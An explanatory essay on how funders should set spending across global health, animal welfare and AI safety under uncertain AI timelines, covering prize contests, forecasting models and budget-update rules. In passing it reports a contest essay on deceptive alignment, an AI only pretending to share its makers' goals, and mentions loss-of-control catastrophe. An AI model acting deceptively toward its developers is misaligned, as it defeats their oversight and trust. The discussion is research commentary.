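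It also lowered the funding bar for all its global health and wellbeing work from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme meets that bar if it provides a year of healthy life for $100, compared with $50 under the old bar. The bar was also at this level in 2022–23.

Coefficient Giving's main reason was that it expects Good Ventures and other donors to give much more to global health in future. If new donors will soon fund the best remaining programmes, existing money does more good if spent now, while those programmes still lack funds. As in AI safety, organisations also need time to grow before they can use larger sums.

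The more certain a foundation is that other donors will give later, the more it should spend now. Suppose it has $2 billion to spend over two years, and the good done each year is proportional to the logarithm of total spending by all donors. If no one else gives, it should spend $1 billion a year. If other donors are certain to give $1 billion in the second year, it should spend $1.5 billion in the first, so that total spending is equal in both years. If there is only a 50% chance of that money, it should spend about $1.16 billion in the first year, an increase only about a third as large as certainty would justify. The increase is smaller because spending more in the first year would leave the second badly underfunded if the money didn't arrive.

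AI progress was a secondary reason for spending faster. Berger and Reid have different timelines, but they and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid. If AI goes very badly, unspent health money will be useless. Both possibilities favour spending a fixed sum faster.

Shorter timelines could greatly change how fast funders should spend on global health and animal welfare. The spending formula for safety money also applies to these causes if money left over when AI arrives does no good. Returns probably diminish more slowly in global health than in AI safety, because a charity can often extend a proven programme to another district. With an η of 0.6 and 5% investment returns, the best rate of spending is about 1% a year if the median wait for AI is 20 years and 10% if it is 10 years.

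However, one of the futures Mousa describes would make aid more necessary. AI could take over the outsourced office work that has helped some poor countries grow, and factories could move back to rich countries. A funder who thinks this likely should keep more money for after AI arrives. Good Ventures had also long preferred to spend faster, so outsiders can't tell how much of the extra $825 million was due to shorter timelines.

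GiveWell received so much of the increase partly because of the exchange rate between its units and Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving's new bar is about 4.5x in GiveWell's units, and GiveWell had already lowered its own bar from 8x to 6x, so GiveWell's weakest grants are about a third more cost-effective than Coefficient Giving requires. Without December's 44% revision, the same bar would have been about 6.5x, and those grants would have fallen just short. Coefficient Giving warns against taking these estimates literally, but they affect where hundreds of millions of dollars go.

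Coefficient Giving described the increase as a one-off surge. Reid has since announced another $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2027–2028, which averages more per year than the 2026 figure.

### Objections to the surge

Dalva thought the $1 billion was a mistake because spending on AI, biosecurity, American democracy and new farming technology would do far more good per dollar over ten years. People replied that Coefficient Giving also had plenty of money for those causes, and cited Moskovitz's statement that budgets were surging in every category. Dalva then became much less opposed. Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget has grown faster than its overall giving, so the surge has not visibly taken money from AI work. But a dollar spent on health this year can't go to AI safety later, so anyone who thinks an extra dollar does ten times as much good in AI safety should object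 to the health spending even while both budgets grow.

Another objection, which Coefficient Giving concedes, is that the extra money will do less good per dollar. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that its lower bar may lead to about $90 million in additional grants this year. That is a small part of the increase, since GiveWell also expanded its research team from 38 to 79 people in two years and began looking for larger projects. It lists these changes, along with cuts in foreign aid, among the causes of its growth, but does not list AI timelines.

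Critics also worry about dependence on two organisations. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* notes that the FTX Foundation's collapse did a lot of damage, although the foundation provided a fairly small share of the field's money. One critic said that donors who give millions should build other organisations that could use future money, rather than add to GiveWell's funds. The chief executive of Fortify Health, which adds iron to wheat flour in India with GiveWell's support, is more hopeful, arguing in *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* that the commitment could permanently change how much funding such charities can expect. The chief executive acknowledges being a potential beneficiary.

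Coefficient Giving is trying to reduce this dependence. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) offers up to $50 million or more to people who will run new funds. Each fund will address one problem and be able to take at least $100 million from other donors.

### Money that depends on AI shares

Coefficient Giving expects much of its future money to come from "extremely volatile assets", which it doesn't name but which probably include shares in AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. TNW traces the figure to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who counted the holdings of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff. If the owners give away 10% of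 these assets a year, they will give about $37 billion annually, roughly four times what the Gates Foundation gives.

AI may therefore have sped up health spending mainly by creating wealth, and less through AGI timelines. How much reaches global health depends on the value of the assets, the share that owners give away soon and the share of those gifts that goes to health. If owners give away 10% a year and a tenth of that goes to health, $370 billion in assets provides $3.7 billion a year. If the assets lose a quarter of their value, that falls to $2.8 billion. If both shares are also cut to 5%, it falls to $0.7 billion.

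The first of these numbers can change quickly, as the autumn of 2026 showed. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (TNW, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026). Neither index measures the value of Anthropic or OpenAI, but investors who pay less for chip makers will probably also pay less for the AI companies that buy the chips.

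A fall of this size does not by itself undermine the July decision, because nobody knows within a factor of two what share of the wealth will go to health. But lower prices could also make owners delay their gifts, so the three numbers may fall together. Coefficient Giving thinks the money is as likely to be much more than expected as it is to be low or zero. GiveWell still plans for growth in *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026), with at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 to 2032 and more than $1 billion for other programmes in 2027 alone.

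AI shares are a particularly poor way to save for global health. They are worth most if AI succeeds, when poor countries may need less aid, and least if AI disappoints and poverty continues as before. They suit AI safety better, because they tend to gain value when dangerous AI is near. A donor with AI shares who cares mostly about global health therefore has a stronger reason to sell early than one who cares mostly about AI safety.

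### Animal welfare

Animal advocates face the same choice between quick and slow work. *Transformative AI is not a decisive argument for near term* describes donors and advocates who now favour projects that produce results quickly because they expect transformative AI soon. It compares stunning shrimp before slaughter, which helps as soon as a producer adopts it, with research by groups such as Wild Animal Initiative that may take 15 years or more to help wild animals.

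The research will help only if funding lasts, politics stays stable and people still control what happens in nature. If it depends on five such conditions, and each has an independent 98% chance of lasting another year, the chance that all five last 15 years is 22%. The research would then be the better choice only if, with all five conditions in place, it would do about 4.5 times as much good as stunning. Transformative AI makes each condition less likely to last. The essay's guess is that AI strengthens the case for quick projects over slower ones by a factor of three or four.

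That is a large shift, but not enough to rule out every slow project. The essay also argues that almost everyone gives at least a 10% chance that the next ten years pass without very significant change, so a slow project is still the better choice if it would do more than five times as much good as a fast one. At 10%, the required multiple is ten, and five would be right for a 20% chance. Estimates of animal suffering are so uncertain that some long-term research could meet either multiple.

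Projects that produce results quickly may be better even without AI. In the discussion of Häberli's essay, one participant thought the Shrimp Welfare Project would remain extremely cost-effective even if the world were certain to end in ten years, and estimated that it does about 64,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. An estimate that high depends almost entirely on how much a shrimp can suffer and how much weight that suffering deserves, so it provides little evidence about timelines.

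Others would focus on what happens to animals after AI arrives. If AI makes cultured meat cheaper and better than meat from animals, animal farming might largely disappear, and much of today's campaigning would have no lasting effect. But if AI locks in values that permit enormous suffering, influencing those values would matter more than any present reform. *Transformative AI is not a decisive argument for near term* doubts that anyone knows how to influence them reliably. Animal charities could instead keep money and staff in reserve until the options become clearer, though they might then need years to learn what works in a changed world.

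Funders have been slower to change than the debate suggests. According to the essay, most are not yet trying hard to get quick results, which makes extra money for quick projects more valuable. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving funds farm animal welfare, including work on shrimp, because the problem is huge and neglected. Berger did not mention AI timelines. Mousa's call for proposals concerns human health and incomes. A large animal welfare funder with short timelines could put most new money into reforms that take effect within a few years, and keep funding wild animal research with a small grant so that the field still exists if AI comes late.

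## How large a change of estimate should move money

AI forecasts change several times a year, but a funder can't rewrite its budget each time, because new plans take staff time and grantees need some stability. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published how far its estimates would have to move before it would greatly change its work, and offered large prizes to anyone who could move them that far.

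### The Future Fund's thresholds

Beckstead gave his own estimates, as the odds at which he would have been willing to bet on either side. He defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that would change the world as much as that.

| Question | Estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |
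| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

An analysis that moved an estimate to a threshold would win $500,000. Moving the first or third estimate below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. A panel of superforecasters could also award $200,000 to an entry that the fund had wrongly passed over.

The fund made AI one of its top priorities based on judgements it thought few people had examined properly. It suspected that AI was a distraction, that AI deserved even more money, or that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem. Finding out could change where it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. It paid only for large changes to its estimates because these would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for its grants.

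If the 15% chance of catastrophe also applies to AGI that arrives by 2043, the overall risk from AGI by that date is 0.2 × 0.15, or 3%. Reaching either upper threshold would slightly more than double this risk, and reaching either lower threshold would roughly halve it. By Bayes' rule, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of between about 2 and 3.3, which is fairly modest for a $500,000 prize.

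The prize covered AI timelines and risk but not how much good each dollar spent on safety would do. One reader thought it would be very hard to argue the risk down from 15% to 1.5%, but easier to argue that solving alignment would cost ten times as much as the fund expected. Either change would make safety grants about a tenth as cost-effective. Other readers objected that two essays might each move an estimate halfway to a threshold, and neither would win. Beckstead replied that the prize was an experiment and that the fund had started with questions it could judge fairly cleanly.

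FTX failed before the December deadline. The fund's team resigned on 10 November and said in a letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many promised grants (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

A funder that still used these thresholds would have to decide which forecasters to trust. Ord gives transformative AI more than a 50% chance by 2043, which is above the upper threshold. The LEAP panel's answers imply roughly 27% for its own definition of AGI, which is close to the Future Fund's initial estimate.

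### Open Philanthropy's contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, launched a smaller successor to the Future Fund's contest, with $225,000 in prizes. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) hoped it would encourage people to publish work they had begun for the earlier contest. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. They didn't have to move an estimate by any set amount, and an essay could win by clarifying a concept or finding a question worth further research.

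According to Open Philanthropy's contest rules (2023), the judges' own estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same as the Future Fund's two thresholds. Their estimates for catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, which is wider than the Future Fund's thresholds. Estimates within one funder therefore already differed by more than a shift that would have won $500,000. Who sets such a funder's budget can matter as much as a year of new evidence.

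*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners of the contest, which drew 135 entries. The first prizes of $50,000 went to the essay on interest rates by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish and to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI trained in the usual way has less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptively aligned, meaning it only pretends to share its makers' goals. Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for using reference classes to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won $25,000 each, Cohen for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe and Bates for analyzing uncertainty in estimates of AI risk.

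Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 persuasion tournament, which it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The tournament's superforecasters had estimated a far lower risk from AI than the experts had.

When a reader asked how much the contest had changed minds, Schukraft replied that the winning entries together had not moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges had looked for the best challenges to their views, so the winners were unsurprisingly less worried about AI than the judges were. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay himself, noticed that five of the six winners wrote about risk rather than timelines. The contest therefore gave Open Philanthropy little reason to change its timelines.

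An estimate can change a lot without new evidence, as the discussion of Bates's essay shows. Bates combined forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds, and some readers thought he should have averaged the probabilities. If three forecasters give 1%, 10% and 50%, the average probability is 20%, but the geometric mean of the odds converts to a probability of 9%. Using the geometric mean instead of the average roughly halves the estimate, which is as large a change as the Future Fund's lower thresholds required.

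### Why a small update is worth so little

One reader of the Future Fund's announcement argued that an update that goes a tenth of the way to a threshold has about a hundredth of the value of one that reaches it. Suppose a funder gives short and long timelines a 50% chance each and splits its money equally between work suited to each. If the chance of short timelines rises to 51%, the funder should move 1% of its budget, and that money will do only slightly more good than if it had stayed where it was. A ten-point update moves ten times as much money, and each dollar moved does about ten times as much extra good, so the total gain is about 100 times as large.

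If returns are logarithmic, we can express the benefit of changing the plan as the extra money that would do as much good.

| Chance of short timelines | Budget moved | Benefit, as extra money on a $100 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | $1 million | $20,000 |
| 50% to 60% | $10 million | $2 million |
| 50% to 75% | $25 million | $14 million |

On this calculation, a contest that cost $300,000 would pay for itself if it correctly moved the split of a $100 million budget by about four percentage points. It could also pay for itself later by improving future decisions.

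The rule applies only to a funder whose money already matches its beliefs. Another reader imagined a funder that splits its money equally when an adviser thinks the right split is 60:40. The adviser would value moving the first 1% highly, perhaps ten times as much as the funder would, and moving the last 1% very little. A funder that decided two years ago that AI was coming sooner, but never changed its grants, therefore has a lot to gain from changing them now, even if this month's news is minor.

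### Cook's two timelines

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) addresses this question with the spending model described earlier. The funder is unsure whether timelines are short (median 2027) or medium (median 2039). It chooses the best spending plan for its mixture of the two, then changes its beliefs. Cook compares the old plan with the new one, judging both by the new beliefs.

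If a funder goes from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, replanning raises the model's measure of success by 40%. This gain is relative, like raising a 10% chance of success to 14%. Replanning after the opposite change gains 20%. When the weight on either view changes by less than 10 percentage points, replanning gains little or nothing. For a funder that starts near an even split, even a move from 40% to 60% gains very little.

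The expected value of studying timelines is lower than these figures, because a study may change nothing. If a funder is nearly certain of medium timelines and sees a 5% chance that more research would make it nearly certain of short ones, the expected gain is about 2%. Cook is inconsistent about who gains more from correcting a mistake. Cook gives the larger gain to people who wrongly expected medium timelines in the summary, but writes in the analysis that people who are very confident of short timelines have more to gain from checking them. The finding about small changes seems more reliable, since it agrees with the simpler argument above.

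Cook also gives the dates that result from mixing the two views.

| Weight on short timelines | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

In the middle of the table, ten points of weight move the median by about a year. A one-year revision should therefore have changed such a funder's plan very little in 2022, when 2030 was eight years away. A year matters more when AI is closer. Under the simple spending formula, with 5% investment returns and an exponent of 0.3, cutting the median wait from twelve years to eleven raises the best spending rate from 6.1% to 6.9% a year. Cutting it from three years to two raises the rate from 31% to 47%. A funder with Kokotajlo's dates therefore has good reason to follow each revision closely,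 while one with Ord's can ignore most of them.

### Finishing the three-window example

The same reasoning applies to dividing a budget between causes. In the invented example from the start, a striking result raises the chance of AI arriving by 2030 from 20% to 37.5%. It lowers the chance of arrival in 2031–2040 from 40% to 37.5%, and after 2040 from 40% to 25%.

Funders disagree about leverage, so this example uses two invented sets of figures. A funder who thinks safety money does most good in the 2030s might use 2, 3 and 1 for the three windows. The value of safety money then rises from 2.0 to 0.375 × 2 + 0.375 × 3 + 0.25 × 1, or 2.125. A funder who thinks early arrival offers the most leverage might use 4, 2 and 1, and the value then rises from 2.0 to 2.5. If a second cause is worth 2.0 throughout and returns are logarithmic, each cause gets money in proportion to its value.

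| Leverage in the three windows | Safety's share before | Safety's share after | Benefit of moving the money, per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | 50% | 51.5% | $46,000 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 50% | 55.6% | $620,000 |

The result nearly doubles the chance of early arrival but moves only $1.5 million or $5.6 million, depending on the funder. The first funder would gain so little from the change that a few months of staff time spent on it could cost more than the gain. Even certainty that AI will arrive by 2030 would leave the first funder's split at 50%, because safety money would again be worth 2.0. The same certainty would raise the second funder's safety share to 67%. In this example, it matters more to work out leverage than arrival dates.

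The shares also depend on how fast returns diminish. Suppose the good done by spending x on either cause is proportional to x^η, multiplied by that cause's value. Safety's share after the update is then:

| Returns to both causes | Leverage 2, 3, 1 | Leverage 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 51.5% | 55.6% |
| η = 0.5 (doubling spending does 41% more good) | 53.0% | 61.0% |
| η = 0.8 (doubling spending does 74% more good) | 57.5% | 75.3% |

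A funder with plenty of good projects left to fund in both causes should therefore move much more money on the same news, while one running short of good safety projects should move little, regardless of the forecasts.

Actual budgets have changed far more than this, but mostly for other reasons. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026, a fivefold increase that nearly matches the growth in its AI safety grants. Shorter timelines may explain some of the biosecurity increase too, but growth in both areas suggests that more money became available for several causes.

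### When better dates stop mattering

Some campaigners for a pause in advanced AI development think more precise timelines no longer affect what anyone should do. In their view, the danger has been close and serious enough to act on for at least two years. They think a plan that needs changing whenever a new model appears is too fragile, and that funders should choose one that works for a wide range of dates. They argue a pause would help whether AI arrives in two years or ten.

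They also see people abandon projects that would do their best work in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster. Suppose a project does 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second and 3 in its third, and the alternative is to search for six months and then start a project that does 2 units a year. Either choice would do 3 units of good if AI arrived in exactly two years, but if AI took three years, the original project would do 6 and the replacement only 5. People who treat the median date as a deadline ignore the half of the probability that lies after it.

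Defenders of forecasting agree that people should plan for a range of dates, but not that everyone already knows enough to act. Most officials and many others who will make important decisions about AI don't expect it to transform the world within a decade. Measurements and forecasts have helped persuade some of them to take the possibility seriously. Timeline models can also calm people down, since they sometimes give later dates than AI companies do. The campaigners answer that giving dates starts arguments about the forecast and distracts from the danger.

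Both sides have a point, because some decisions depend on dates much more than others. Conrad (2026), who funds work on alternatives to meat, argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that a 25–60% chance of transformative AI within five years justifies preparing for it now. For instance, if AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, regulation may become the main obstacle, so funders should pay for more work on regulation. A funder who puts the chance at 25% and one who puts it at 60% could both make that grant. But in the earlier example, the choice between quick and slow aid projects changed when the median wait fell below about four and a half years, so a funder whose estimate is close to that point should pay for a better one.

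Conrad compares such preparation to planning for an election. In 2023 and 2024, health and climate funders could see that Donald Trump had roughly a 50% chance of winning, but most did little to prepare for large cuts to foreign aid and climate spending. They didn't need a more accurate forecast to know that preparing was worthwhile. One reader found it odd to expect AI so soon and still fund other causes. Conrad agreed that more people should consider switching, but thought most grantmakers are more useful in fields they already know.

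People also disagree about whether funders should pay for forecasting at all. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argues that years of work and tens of millions of dollars a year have produced little of use. Defenders say many of the benefits are confidential, which makes the claim hard to check. In one public example, the 2022 tournament partly inspired Open Philanthropy to fund better AI benchmarks. Forecasters had expected models to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. This kind of forecasting research is easier to justify than another estimate of the median date, because it changed what a funder paid for.

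### Naming the triggers in advance

A funder can decide in advance what it will do if a result appears and what it will do if it doesn't. In the three-window example, the striking result has a 32% chance of appearing. A funder using leverage figures of 4, 2 and 1 should give safety 55.6% of its money if it appears and 46.9% if it doesn't. Writing down both numbers beforehand makes it harder to react only to alarming news. To do so, staff must also judge how surprising the result would be, and they can do this while they are still calm.

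The calculation also gives a limit on what the answer is worth. The expected gain from having it before setting a $100 million budget, called its value of information, is equivalent to about $350,000, or about $23,000 with leverage figures of 2, 3 and 1. Delaying good grants for months to wait for the answer would probably cost more.

Popular questions are often not the best triggers. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. A question scored well if its answer was likely to change that estimate a lot, so a question about a shocking event that almost certainly wouldn't happen scored badly. Among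 questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

One of the highest-scoring questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of its population for more than a year. It captured 3.6% of the information in a perfect answer about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best question from the forecasting sites. So few people took part that the exact scores mean little, and the method took a lot of work. A funder could use a shorter version by asking each staff member for one or two results that would change their grants.

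A funder should also state what each trigger would change. The experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI restricted people in this way, but one reader pointed out that such an event might lower the risk by frightening governments into acting. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project that brought sceptics and concerned participants together. The concerned group expected the risk to be lower if a series of increasingly harmful incidents occurred, mostly for the same reason. A funder might respond to such an event by paying for more policy work while public attention lasts, whether or not it raises its estimate of danger.

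Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a useful question for a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%. There is a 20% chance that the answer would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.4%; otherwise, the estimate would fall to 0.4%. An estimate of 3.4% is still low, but it is more than three times the original, which could matter a great deal to a budget. However, one sceptic in the project thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Someone who holds that view can ignore such a change in the estimate and look for evidence about which policies work.

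### Forecasts that swing both ways

Between April 2025 and August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its timeline estimates later and then earlier again. A funder that had closed programmes after the first change might have had to rebuild them within months.

When a forecast may swing back, a funder can move halfway towards its new ideal budget. The loss from a slightly wrong split grows with the square of the error, so moving halfway removes three-quarters of the loss. In the 4, 2, 1 example, that means moving $2.8 million instead of $5.6 million. If the forecast then returns to where it began, the loss is a quarter of what it would have been after a full move. But if the budget was already far behind the funder's beliefs before the latest news, halfway should be measured from the old budget to the ideal one, and the first step may still be large.

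A funder deciding how quickly to move should also consider the cost of changing back. Suppose the full move is worth $620,000 and there is a 40% chance that the funder will want to reverse it next year. If closing the new programme would cost $2 million, the expected cost of reversal is $800,000, and the funder should wait or find a cheaper way to start. If closing it would cost $500,000, the expected cost is $200,000, and the funder should go ahead.

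Paying for extra computing time, a short research project or a pilot is usually easy to reverse. Founding an institute or persuading experienced people to leave secure jobs is much harder to undo. A grantee offered only one year of money may be unable to hire anyone good, so a funder could promise several years of basic support and make the rest of a large increase depend on later reviews. Saving the money is only partly reversible, because AI may arrive before the funder spends it.

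Small changes can add up. If a funder reviews its budget only when a single update moves its estimate by at least ten points, five updates of four points in the same direction will never trigger a review, although together they move the estimate by 20 points. The funder should compare each new estimate with the one it used to set the current budget.
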